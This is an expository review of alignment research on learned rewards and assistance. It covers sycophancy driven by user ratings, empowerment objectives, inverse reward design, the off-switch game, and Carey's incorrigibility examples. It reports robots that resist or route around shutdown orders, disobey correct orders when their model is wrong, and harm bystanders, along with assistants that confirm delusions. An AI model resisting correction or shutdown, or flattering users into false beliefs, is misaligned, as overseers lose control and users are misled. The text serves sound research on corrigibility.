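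This is the closest public case to a large-scale failure of a reward learned from ordinary users, but OpenAI changed the reward itself, so it does not show the effect of optimising a fixed reward harder. OpenAI also changed several other things at the same time, including the model's use of memory and more recent data, and its account does not compare versions trained with and without the ratings. OpenAI itself concluded that the ratings contributed, which is plausible. The favourable user test supports this diagnosis, because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward.

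### What users approved of in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. (Myers and colleagues use "empowerment" differently, to mean influence over events.) A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation sample, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

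Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality (for instance by confirming a delusion about surveillance), appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer still. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. Signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude wrote, appeared in 0.018 per cent. These figures would not include people who never came back to complain.

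Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it. A reward learned from these ratings could penalise harm that users notice during the conversation and favour harm that they don't notice.

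The ratings do not show that the distortion caused the approval. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may be more likely to give a thumbs-up whatever it replies. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

It is just as hard to say whether training caused the distortion. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations during 2025 and rose sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was spread over several months. Over the same period, more users appeared to be vulnerable and the topics of conversation shifted, although the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any one cause. Isolating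 the effect of the reward would require training otherwise identical models on different rewards and randomly assigning users to them.

They ran one controlled test of the reward. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a preference model, which is a reward model trained on judgements about which answers are more helpful, honest and harmless. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as they chose from more samples. The preference model showed little of the bias in users' ratings, but it did not correct the problem either. However, choosing the best of 32 answers corresponds to a KL of only 2.5, and in the curves Gao and colleagues measured, the damage often appeared only with much stronger optimisation.

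## Assistants that act on a mistaken goal

An assistant that works alongside a person changes what the person can do next. If it has inferred the wrong goal, its help may prevent the person from taking the actions that would have revealed the right goal. A reward model learned from a fixed set of recordings can also be wrong, but the robot's later actions cannot change those recordings.

### A block on the goal

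In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in a grid world. A simulated person heads for a goal square, but blocks too heavy for them to move are in the way. A helper can move any block to an adjacent free square. The helper sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, so it keeps a list of candidate goals and updates the probability of each after every action the person takes.

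When this failed, it failed as follows:

1. The helper was mistaken or unsure about the goal, and moved a block onto the true goal square.
2. The person walked to the square beside the block and waited, because they could get no closer.
3. Waiting gave the helper no new evidence about the goal, so it left the block where it was.
4. The person went on waiting until the trial ended after 1,000 steps.

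Suppose the helper assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a wrong goal and 20 per cent to the true one. If its model of the person makes waiting equally likely under either goal, Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged however long the person waits. A better model of the person could help, since someone who wanted to be elsewhere would walk away. But it would not help if the helper's list of possible goals omitted the true one, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. The person is like the shopper who never noticed the cheap pack of peanuts, except that here the helper took the option away.

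Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with each kind of helper, using random goals. The person started either in the centre of the grid, with a block on each of the four sides, or in a corner behind two blocks. The average number of steps covers only the trials in which the person reached the goal.

| Helper | Success from the centre | Steps | Success from a corner | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
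| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |

Listing every square as a possible goal guarantees that the true goal is on the list, but it worked no better than leaving the true goal out. With so many candidates, the helper had to move blocks while it was still unsure about the goal. The average in that row is only 2.27 steps because it excludes the half of the trials that never finished. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the average would be about 501.

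### Counting what the person can reach

The helper in the fourth row of the table infers no goal. It tries to increase the person's empowerment, which Du and colleagues define as

Emp(s) = max I(A; S_T) = max [ H(S_T) − H(S_T | A) ].

A is a sequence of T actions by the person, S_T is the state that results, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

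A person with a block on every side can reach only their own square, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the helper shifts one block by one square, the person can reach four squares within two steps: their own, the one the block left, and two beyond it. Their empowerment is now log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Counting reachable squares also resolves the deadlock. On otherwise open ground, a person standing beside a block can reach 11 squares within two steps. Pushing the block one square further away raises this to 12, so the helper pushes it. The person then steps onto the goal, though the helper still does not know that this square was the goal.

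This helper is slower because it also opens routes that the person does not need. Du and colleagues concluded that goal inference is better when the list of goals is short and correct. They suggested a hybrid that would switch to empowerment when inference gets stuck.

### Lunar Lander with a copilot

Du and colleagues also tested empowerment on 20 people playing Lunar Lander. Each player had a copilot, a program that saw the player's last 20 inputs and could override the current one. Neither of the two copilots could see the landing site. One trained on the game's reward for landing there, and the other on the same reward plus a small bonus for empowerment. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the bonus measured how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random continuations.

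Players landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot. They reported that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also tended to report more control over the lander with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The empowerment copilot mostly kept the lander slow and stable, which reduced sideways control somewhat.

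This is good evidence that empowerment can help real people, but not that it can replace a reward, because both copilots had trained on the true reward. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 for the empowerment bonus with simulated pilots and chose 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing, presumably because a lander on the ground can no longer go anywhere. The copilot was over-optimising empowerment, much as other systems over-optimise an inferred reward.

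### Measuring the influence a person actually has

Counting reachable states by random simulation becomes impractical in larger worlds. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead learns to estimate a quantity that Myers and colleagues call effective empowerment. Unlike Du's measure, which covers everything the person could do, effective empowerment covers only what the person actually does. It is the information that the person's current action carries about a randomly chosen later state, summed over time with a discount.

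Myers and colleagues train neural networks to distinguish states that really followed a given moment from unrelated ones. One network receives the person's action and another does not. The difference between their scores estimates

log [ P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state) ],

and the helper learns by reinforcement learning to make this large. Suppose a cook ends up at the left counter 30 per cent of the time overall, but 60 per cent of the time after stepping left. When the cook steps left and gets there, the helper earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the helper stands in the way, so that the cook's step makes no difference to where they end up, it earns nothing.

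They also proved the first formal link between empowerment and reward:

√Emp ≤ (β/e)·J,

where Emp is now effective empowerment, e is 2.718, β is the person's reliability in the Boltzmann rule, and J is the reward the person receives, averaged over everything they might want and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With β = 2 and an effective empowerment of 0.1, the average reward must be at least 0.43.

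The theorem assumes that the person could want any state as much as any other, that every state is reachable, and that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with full knowledge of how the helper behaves. The theorem therefore relies on a model of the human, although the algorithm does not. Because J is an average over possible rewards, it can be high even when the result is bad for the person the helper is assisting.

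The theorem also requires the discount factor γ to be close enough to 1, which weakens its guarantee. Suppose that at each step a person moves to one of two squares, choosing each about equally often. Each move affects only where they stand next, so it carries less information about a later state the further ahead that state tends to be. Effective empowerment is about 0.04 when γ is 0.9 and 0.005 when γ is 0.99. Both effective empowerment and the guaranteed reward fall towards zero as γ approaches 1.

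### Scores in a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a policy trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du's method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
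| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Cramped Room, the person would have done better with a helper that moved at random than with one that inferred a reward. This looks like the harm that Myers and colleagues warn about, but it may instead come from estimating a reasonable objective poorly. Du's method infers no reward and scored only 5, so a poor estimate is enough to make a helper worse than random. A clumsy helper also gets in the way more in a narrow room, which may be why reward inference roughly matched the random helper in the other two kitchens.

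The reward-inference helper used IQ-Learn, a method that first estimates how valuable each action is to the person and then works out a reward from those values. To test whether that reward was misidentified, as in the feeding experiments, one could check whether it rates the 39-point helper above the 91-point one. Myers and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the result supports their method more clearly than it supports their warning.

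One episode in the Coordination Ring shows that this kind of help is not always the most efficient. The helper waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was already nearly full. Adding the onion there increased the effect of the person's choice, which finishing the other dish would not have done.

### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

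A coding assistant can also act on a mistaken goal, by writing a long block of code for a function the programmer did not have in mind. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to complete only the predictable part of the code and then stop. A predictable action can carry only a little information about the future, so typing predictable text gives a programmer little influence. The assistant should therefore write that text and leave the decisions to the programmer.

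To build the training examples, Ellis and colleagues took existing programs, cut each at a random point and kept the longest continuation that satisfied

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η,

where P is the probability that a language model assigns and η is a threshold. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 80 per cent. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 94 per cent, but all four have only 47 per cent. The assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

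In simulations where another language model played the programmer, its success rate on hard problems was on average 192 per cent higher with assistants trained this way than with a conventionally trained assistant. The simulated programmer had an unusual advantage because the same model had written the programs in the training data, but the method also achieved the highest success rate when a different model played the programmer.

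Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with the assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them (78 per cent) said they would prefer to use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

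The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made about 333, averaging 82. People may simply have liked shorter, less frequent suggestions. The comparison does not show that empowerment is better than an inferred reward, because the other assistant was not trained on one. The method also relied partly on human preferences. Ellis and colleagues chose a threshold of η = 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above 6 per cent, after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer it. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where a predictable line is usually harmless. In other software, a programmer might want to reconsider a predictable choice, such as a common but insecure default.

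### Keeping several goals in play

Goal inference has improved too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to watch someone at work and keep updating a set of possible goals. For each goal i, the model states a probability qᵢ, and its training reward is

Σ qᵢ·[ log P(actions | goal i) + log P(goal i) ] − Σ qᵢ·log qᵢ.

The first term favours goals that explain the person's actions, the second favours goals that are plausible to begin with, and the last discourages the model from settling on one goal too early. The second term prevents a form of reward hacking in which the model explains any action in a kitchen by guessing that the person wants to move every object in it.

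In simulated household tasks, such as laying a table, the helper made the person 19.1 per cent faster. If a task takes 60 minutes alone and 50 with help, the speedup is 60/50 − 1 = 20 per cent. A version that considered only one goal at a time produced a 10.3 per cent speedup, and one trained without the last term produced 5.2 per cent. In a separate grid world, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 produced no speedup, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round before it could pick anything up.

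The results also held with real people. Twelve participants controlled the main character in four household tasks and were 19.7 per cent faster with the helper (standard error 6.3 percentage points).

Neither setting tests the failure that Du and colleagues found, though. In the grid world, Zhang and colleagues gave the helper hand-written rules for yielding to the person, keeping paths clear and avoiding deadlock. In the household tasks, the person always had one of five known types of goal, and mistakes did little harm. A helper that pursued random goals slowed the person by only 2.2 per cent, whereas one misplaced block in Du's grid stopped the person from ever finishing. Considering several possible goals helps most when the person can still act in ways that distinguish them.

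### Harm to people the assistant ignores

An assistant that knows its user's goal can still leave someone else stuck. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to small grid worlds like Du's. The assistant helped only the user, trying either to increase the user's empowerment or to get the user to a goal. Yang and colleagues call the second approach goal inference, but they gave that assistant the user's goal, so a wrong inference could not have caused the bystander's harm.

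The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less influence over future states than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

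Empowerment did much less harm with the last two sets of abilities, but with the first two, the difference between the objectives could be due to chance. The assistant that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, probably because its estimate of the user's future influence already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

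The assistant that optimised for empowerment blocked the bystander in a different way. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began behind a box in a corner and the assistant never moved it. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident, so the rates partly measure help that the bystander did not get, and they do not show how much influence the bystander lost.

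Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the user's assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward.

A plain sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh the other's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that gives more weight to people with little power:

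total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·power),

where the sum runs over everyone affected and ξ sets how strongly the total favours equality. Take ξ = 1. If the user has 3 bits of power and the bystander has none, the total is −log₂(1/8 + 1), or about −0.17. If each has 1 bit, the total is 0, so the assistant prefers the equal outcome even though the plain sum falls from 3 to 2.

### The case against empowerment

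People often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, but people would not want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. The same conflict arises in Lunar Lander, where the player wants to land but landing ends the player's influence. A patient who only wants to be fed may have no use for a spoon they can steer anywhere.

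Empowerment is also a proxy, because it counts influence that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* by comparing two assistants for a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The first assistant lets the person reach whichever goal they want, while the second blocks all four goals and gives them a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

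With the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven or none at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the useful assistant, they can reach one of four goals at one of three times or stay where they are, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore provides the switches. Counting only final states, as Du's measure does, also favours the switches, by 64 states to 5. A longer horizon or a bigger board widens the gap without limit.

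Effective empowerment largely avoids this problem, because a person who cares only about the four goals would leave the switches alone and so have no influence to measure. But a related measure of actual influence fails in another case that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe. In this case, a person has two possible goals and reaches the one they pursue 90 per cent of the time. If the controls are then swapped, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, the person's actions still carry 0.9 bits of information about the outcome, but their success rate drops to zero. A person who noticed could swap their own inputs to compensate, and the theorem of Myers and colleagues in effect assumes that they would.

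Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring what people can achieve instead of how much they can influence. For every possible goal g, the assistant estimates C(g), the chance that the person would reach g if they tried, with later success counting for less. The person's power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

with ζ = 2 as the suggested value. Ignoring delays, four certain goals give 2 bits, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. The measure favours the useful assistant over the switchboard and the working controls over the swapped ones.

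But it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, and errors in these made goal inference fail. It requires less than goal inference does, because the assistant does not have to work out which goal the person has, and a mistake about one goal need not ruin its help with the others. The list still matters a great deal. If it includes every arrangement of the seven switches as a possible goal, 64 of those arrangements are reachable, and the switchboard again scores highest, with 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, and they leave experiments to a companion paper.

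## Staying uncertain about the reward and accepting correction

The evidence about what a person wants usually fits several rewards, and a robot can keep a probability for each of them instead of acting on the most likely one. This can make the robot careful only if it also avoids risks or can still learn from the person. A robot that maximises expected reward and will learn nothing more behaves as though the average of its candidate rewards were the true one.

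### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that designers write by hand. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer has only grass and dirt in mind, so the reward contains no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that shortens the trip. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, given the environment the designer wrote it for.

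The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, w the weights of the true reward, and φ̃ the average feature counts of a robot that optimises w̃ in the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w).

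Here w·φ̃ is the true return of that robot's behaviour, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward the robot optimises there. The lava weight therefore multiplies zero everywhere in the formula and drops out. The robot may learn a lot about the grass weight, but if its initial beliefs about the two weights were independent, its belief about the lava weight does not change.

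The robot then needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and each step lowers the score by 0.1. The robot can take a six-step route over one square of lava or a ten-step route around it. The detour scores −1 whatever the lava weight is. The short route scores −0.6 on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would still cross the lava. But the short route's worst possible score is −10.6, so a robot that compares worst cases takes the detour.

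Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a planner of this second kind. It sampled weights from the robot's belief and scored each square using the sampled weights that made it look worst. The result depends on what counts as zero reward. If the designer measures every reward relative to one option, that option scores zero under all the weights and looks safe, so the robot picks it unless another option is better under all of them. Measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in the training environment worked best. Penalties for side effects also depend on a similar choice of baseline.

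The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had lava in 5 per cent of their squares. In one test, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of ground in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The designer's reward used only one sensor. A reward based on the other would have fitted the training maps equally well, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected. In a harder test, the robot had no lava sensor and received 50 numbers describing each square. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the designer's reward literally. Both robots did worse when that reward relied on a program that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

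The same reasoning could have helped the robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head. Its training data fitted the true reward and the learned one equally well, because the two differed only once the spoon had passed the mouth. If the robot had kept both as candidates and planned for whichever gave the lower reward, it would have stopped at the mouth.

This kind of caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid the unfamiliar square even if it contained a pot of gold instead of lava. The candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants.

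Collecting more written rewards can narrow the uncertainty. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) had people write a separate reward for each of several environments, then multiplied their probabilities to find weights that would explain them all. In studies with human participants, this reduced design effort and improved a robot's performance in new environments.

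### What a veto is worth

A robot can propose an action and let the person stop it, instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would choose to do this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes an action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. The person knows which value is correct.

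| Robot's choice | Good case (90%) | Bad case (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −50 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Waiting is worth 5 more than acting, because the person's veto removes a 10 per cent chance of losing 50. For any action with an uncertain value U, the gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min{ E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] }.

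In the example, this is min{9, 5} = 5. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot does not need a separate rule against disabling its off switch, since doing so would lower the reward it expects.

This argument assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to them, understands what the robot is about to do and chooses accordingly. It also assumes that waiting has no downside and that the robot has no other way to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another way to learn about U might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

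People make mistakes, which reduce the value of a veto. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 50 × e = 9 − 14e.

This is more than 4 if the person is wrong less than 36 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With β = 0.1, the person wrongly stops the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one less than 1 per cent of the time, so waiting is still worth about 6.5.

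For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the gain from waiting as

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which is large if the person's choice depends strongly on U. A correction is any case where the person overrules what the robot would have done. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the value that corrections would lose if they were unrelated to U. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would be little evidence of whether the car was driving badly, so the car should not offer the toddler one.

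In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer could exaggerate that uncertainty to make the robot more willing to accept correction, and this did strengthen its reason to wait. But a robot that ignores what it has learned cannot tell which action to propose, and this reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

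### When the robot rules out the truth

Now suppose the robot gives the bad case zero probability. It expects +10 from acting and believes a veto could only prevent something good. If it thinks the person makes even one mistake in a hundred, it values waiting at 9.9 and acting at 10, so it acts. In the bad case, the person loses 50. If the robot had waited, it would have taken the person's veto for a mistake, much as the helper that blocked the person's goal square could never consider a goal missing from its list.

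A robot that is overconfident but not certain can still bypass the person. If the person makes one mistake in a hundred, the robot waits only when it gives the bad case a probability above about 0.2 per cent.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which the robot is uncertain, but about the wrong thing. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows the value of θ, while the robot starts out considering both values equally likely.

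In one robot out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. This robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average over all cases is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the person would do better without the robot. Adding an order to shut down, worth 0, doesn't change this, because the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on.

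Carey compared this with a robot whose program forces it to obey a shutdown order. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route where the shutdown order never reaches it, it does so, and the average falls below zero again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably help either. A large reward makes working robots shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would get by carrying on leaves it indifferent, so even the slightest benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so.

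A defender of reward uncertainty can answer that the designer should have included the possibility of a sign error. Suppose the faulty robot gave the correct formula a probability of 10 per cent and assumed that one order in 200 is a mistake. The person would order the safe action half the time if the correct formula were true, but only by mistake if the faulty one were. A single order for the safe action would raise the probability of the correct formula from 10 to about 92 per cent, and the robot would obey.

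This works for errors that someone has thought of. Carey replies that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, including its prior beliefs and how it classifies actions, and that nobody can compute with so many possibilities. An off switch is meant to work when the designers have made a mistake elsewhere. Carey therefore prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, combined with a robot that has no reason to remove it. Carey thinks such a robot could probably be described as a player in an assistance game.

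### When obeying is better than inferring

A robot with an incomplete model may do better to follow orders than to act on the reward it has inferred. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared the two approaches in a setting where a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They proved that, if the robot's model is right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the reward, given all the orders so far, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives poor orders. The advantage comes from disobeying some orders, and in the long run the robot follows only those that are best for the person.

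The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out a feature that matters. Suppose a robot can feed a patient slowly, at medium speed or fast, and speed is the only feature in its model. A positive weight on speed makes fast feeding best and a negative weight makes slow feeding best, so no weight makes medium speed better than both. When the patient orders medium speed, to avoid both a long wait and a spill, the robot treats the order as a mistake and disobeys.

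Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cared about ten features and chose among ten actions. Robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could perform worse than an obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model. They still learned to outperform an obedient robot, because they could learn that the extra weights were zero. This supports the advice to include more hypotheses rather than fewer. In Hadfield-Menell's later account of this work, the robot with missing features never stops making mistakes, however many orders it receives.

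They also proposed a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. A robot that chooses the weights under which the observed orders are most likely should carry out almost any first order, since some set of weights usually makes that order the best choice. So the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether each order, taken alone, would have led it to infer a reward that favours that order. If orders often fail this check, as the order for medium speed does, the model probably lacks something and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot earned more than the original when features were missing and just as much when none were.

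But the check can fail without warning. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. During the trial period the person always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect. Afterwards the robot performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the person can no longer turn the robot off. The check also cannot reveal that the model is missing a feature, such as lava, if that feature never varied during the trial period.

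Adding hypotheses about the reward makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but it also makes it harder to notice when the true one is missing. With ten actions and nine or more features that vary independently, almost every action is the best one under some weights. The robot can then explain almost any single order, even if its model lacks the feature the person cares about most.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, concluded that no algorithm yet gave a system reason to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples. They also proved that a person can be guaranteed to be, on average, no worse off than some neutral level, even if the system does not know the true reward. This holds if the system always shuts down on request, makes sure that the person asks it to whenever necessary, and can always stop without doing harm. But someone must supervise the system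 constantly and know enough about its plans to recognise when to stop it.

### Acting before the inference is finished

Most of the robots above only received orders or vetoes. In an assistance game, a robot can also ask questions and choose when to ask them. Suppose a care robot is unsure about ten of a patient's preferences. Exactly one of them will matter today, but the robot can't tell in advance which. Answering a question reduces the patient's reward by 0.1. If the robot guesses, it is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess reduces the patient's reward by 1.

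A robot that infers the whole reward before it acts can either ask all ten questions, for a total penalty of 1, or guess when the time comes, for an average penalty of 0.5. A robot that keeps learning while it works asks only the one question it needs to, for a penalty of 0.1. It can also plan around answers it does not have yet. If the patient is asleep and the robot does not know whether they want salt, it can heat the soup and ask about the salt when they wake up.

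Finding such plans is hard. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues showing that, for a fixed human model, finding the best assistant is equivalent to planning in a world where part of the state, namely what the person wants, is hidden. Exact solutions to such problems quickly require too much computation as the problems grow.

The assistant's plans also depend on how it expects the person to behave. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning which of several options is best, helped by a robot that sees their choices but not the results. It finds that people who do better alone do not always do better with help, because the robot benefits more from choices that communicate what the person has learned. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that, in the same setting, a person and a robot can perform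 as well as possible if the person uses choices purely as a code, but arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes it wrongly.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Before 2025, researchers had studied assistance games mostly in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is a simplified version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

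A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warned that it could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

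Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The algorithm uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of actions, and trains the network to choose actions that turn out well. In tests on new houses, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with at most 7 per cent for the standard algorithm.

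The choice of human model also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. Models that assumed nearly optimal building predicted people's actions poorly and finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas people finished 25 per cent. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise added planning to imitation and finished 26 per cent in three minutes.

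The table compares assistants that worked with this simulated person on 1,000 houses. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts code. Another had received further training to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
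| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

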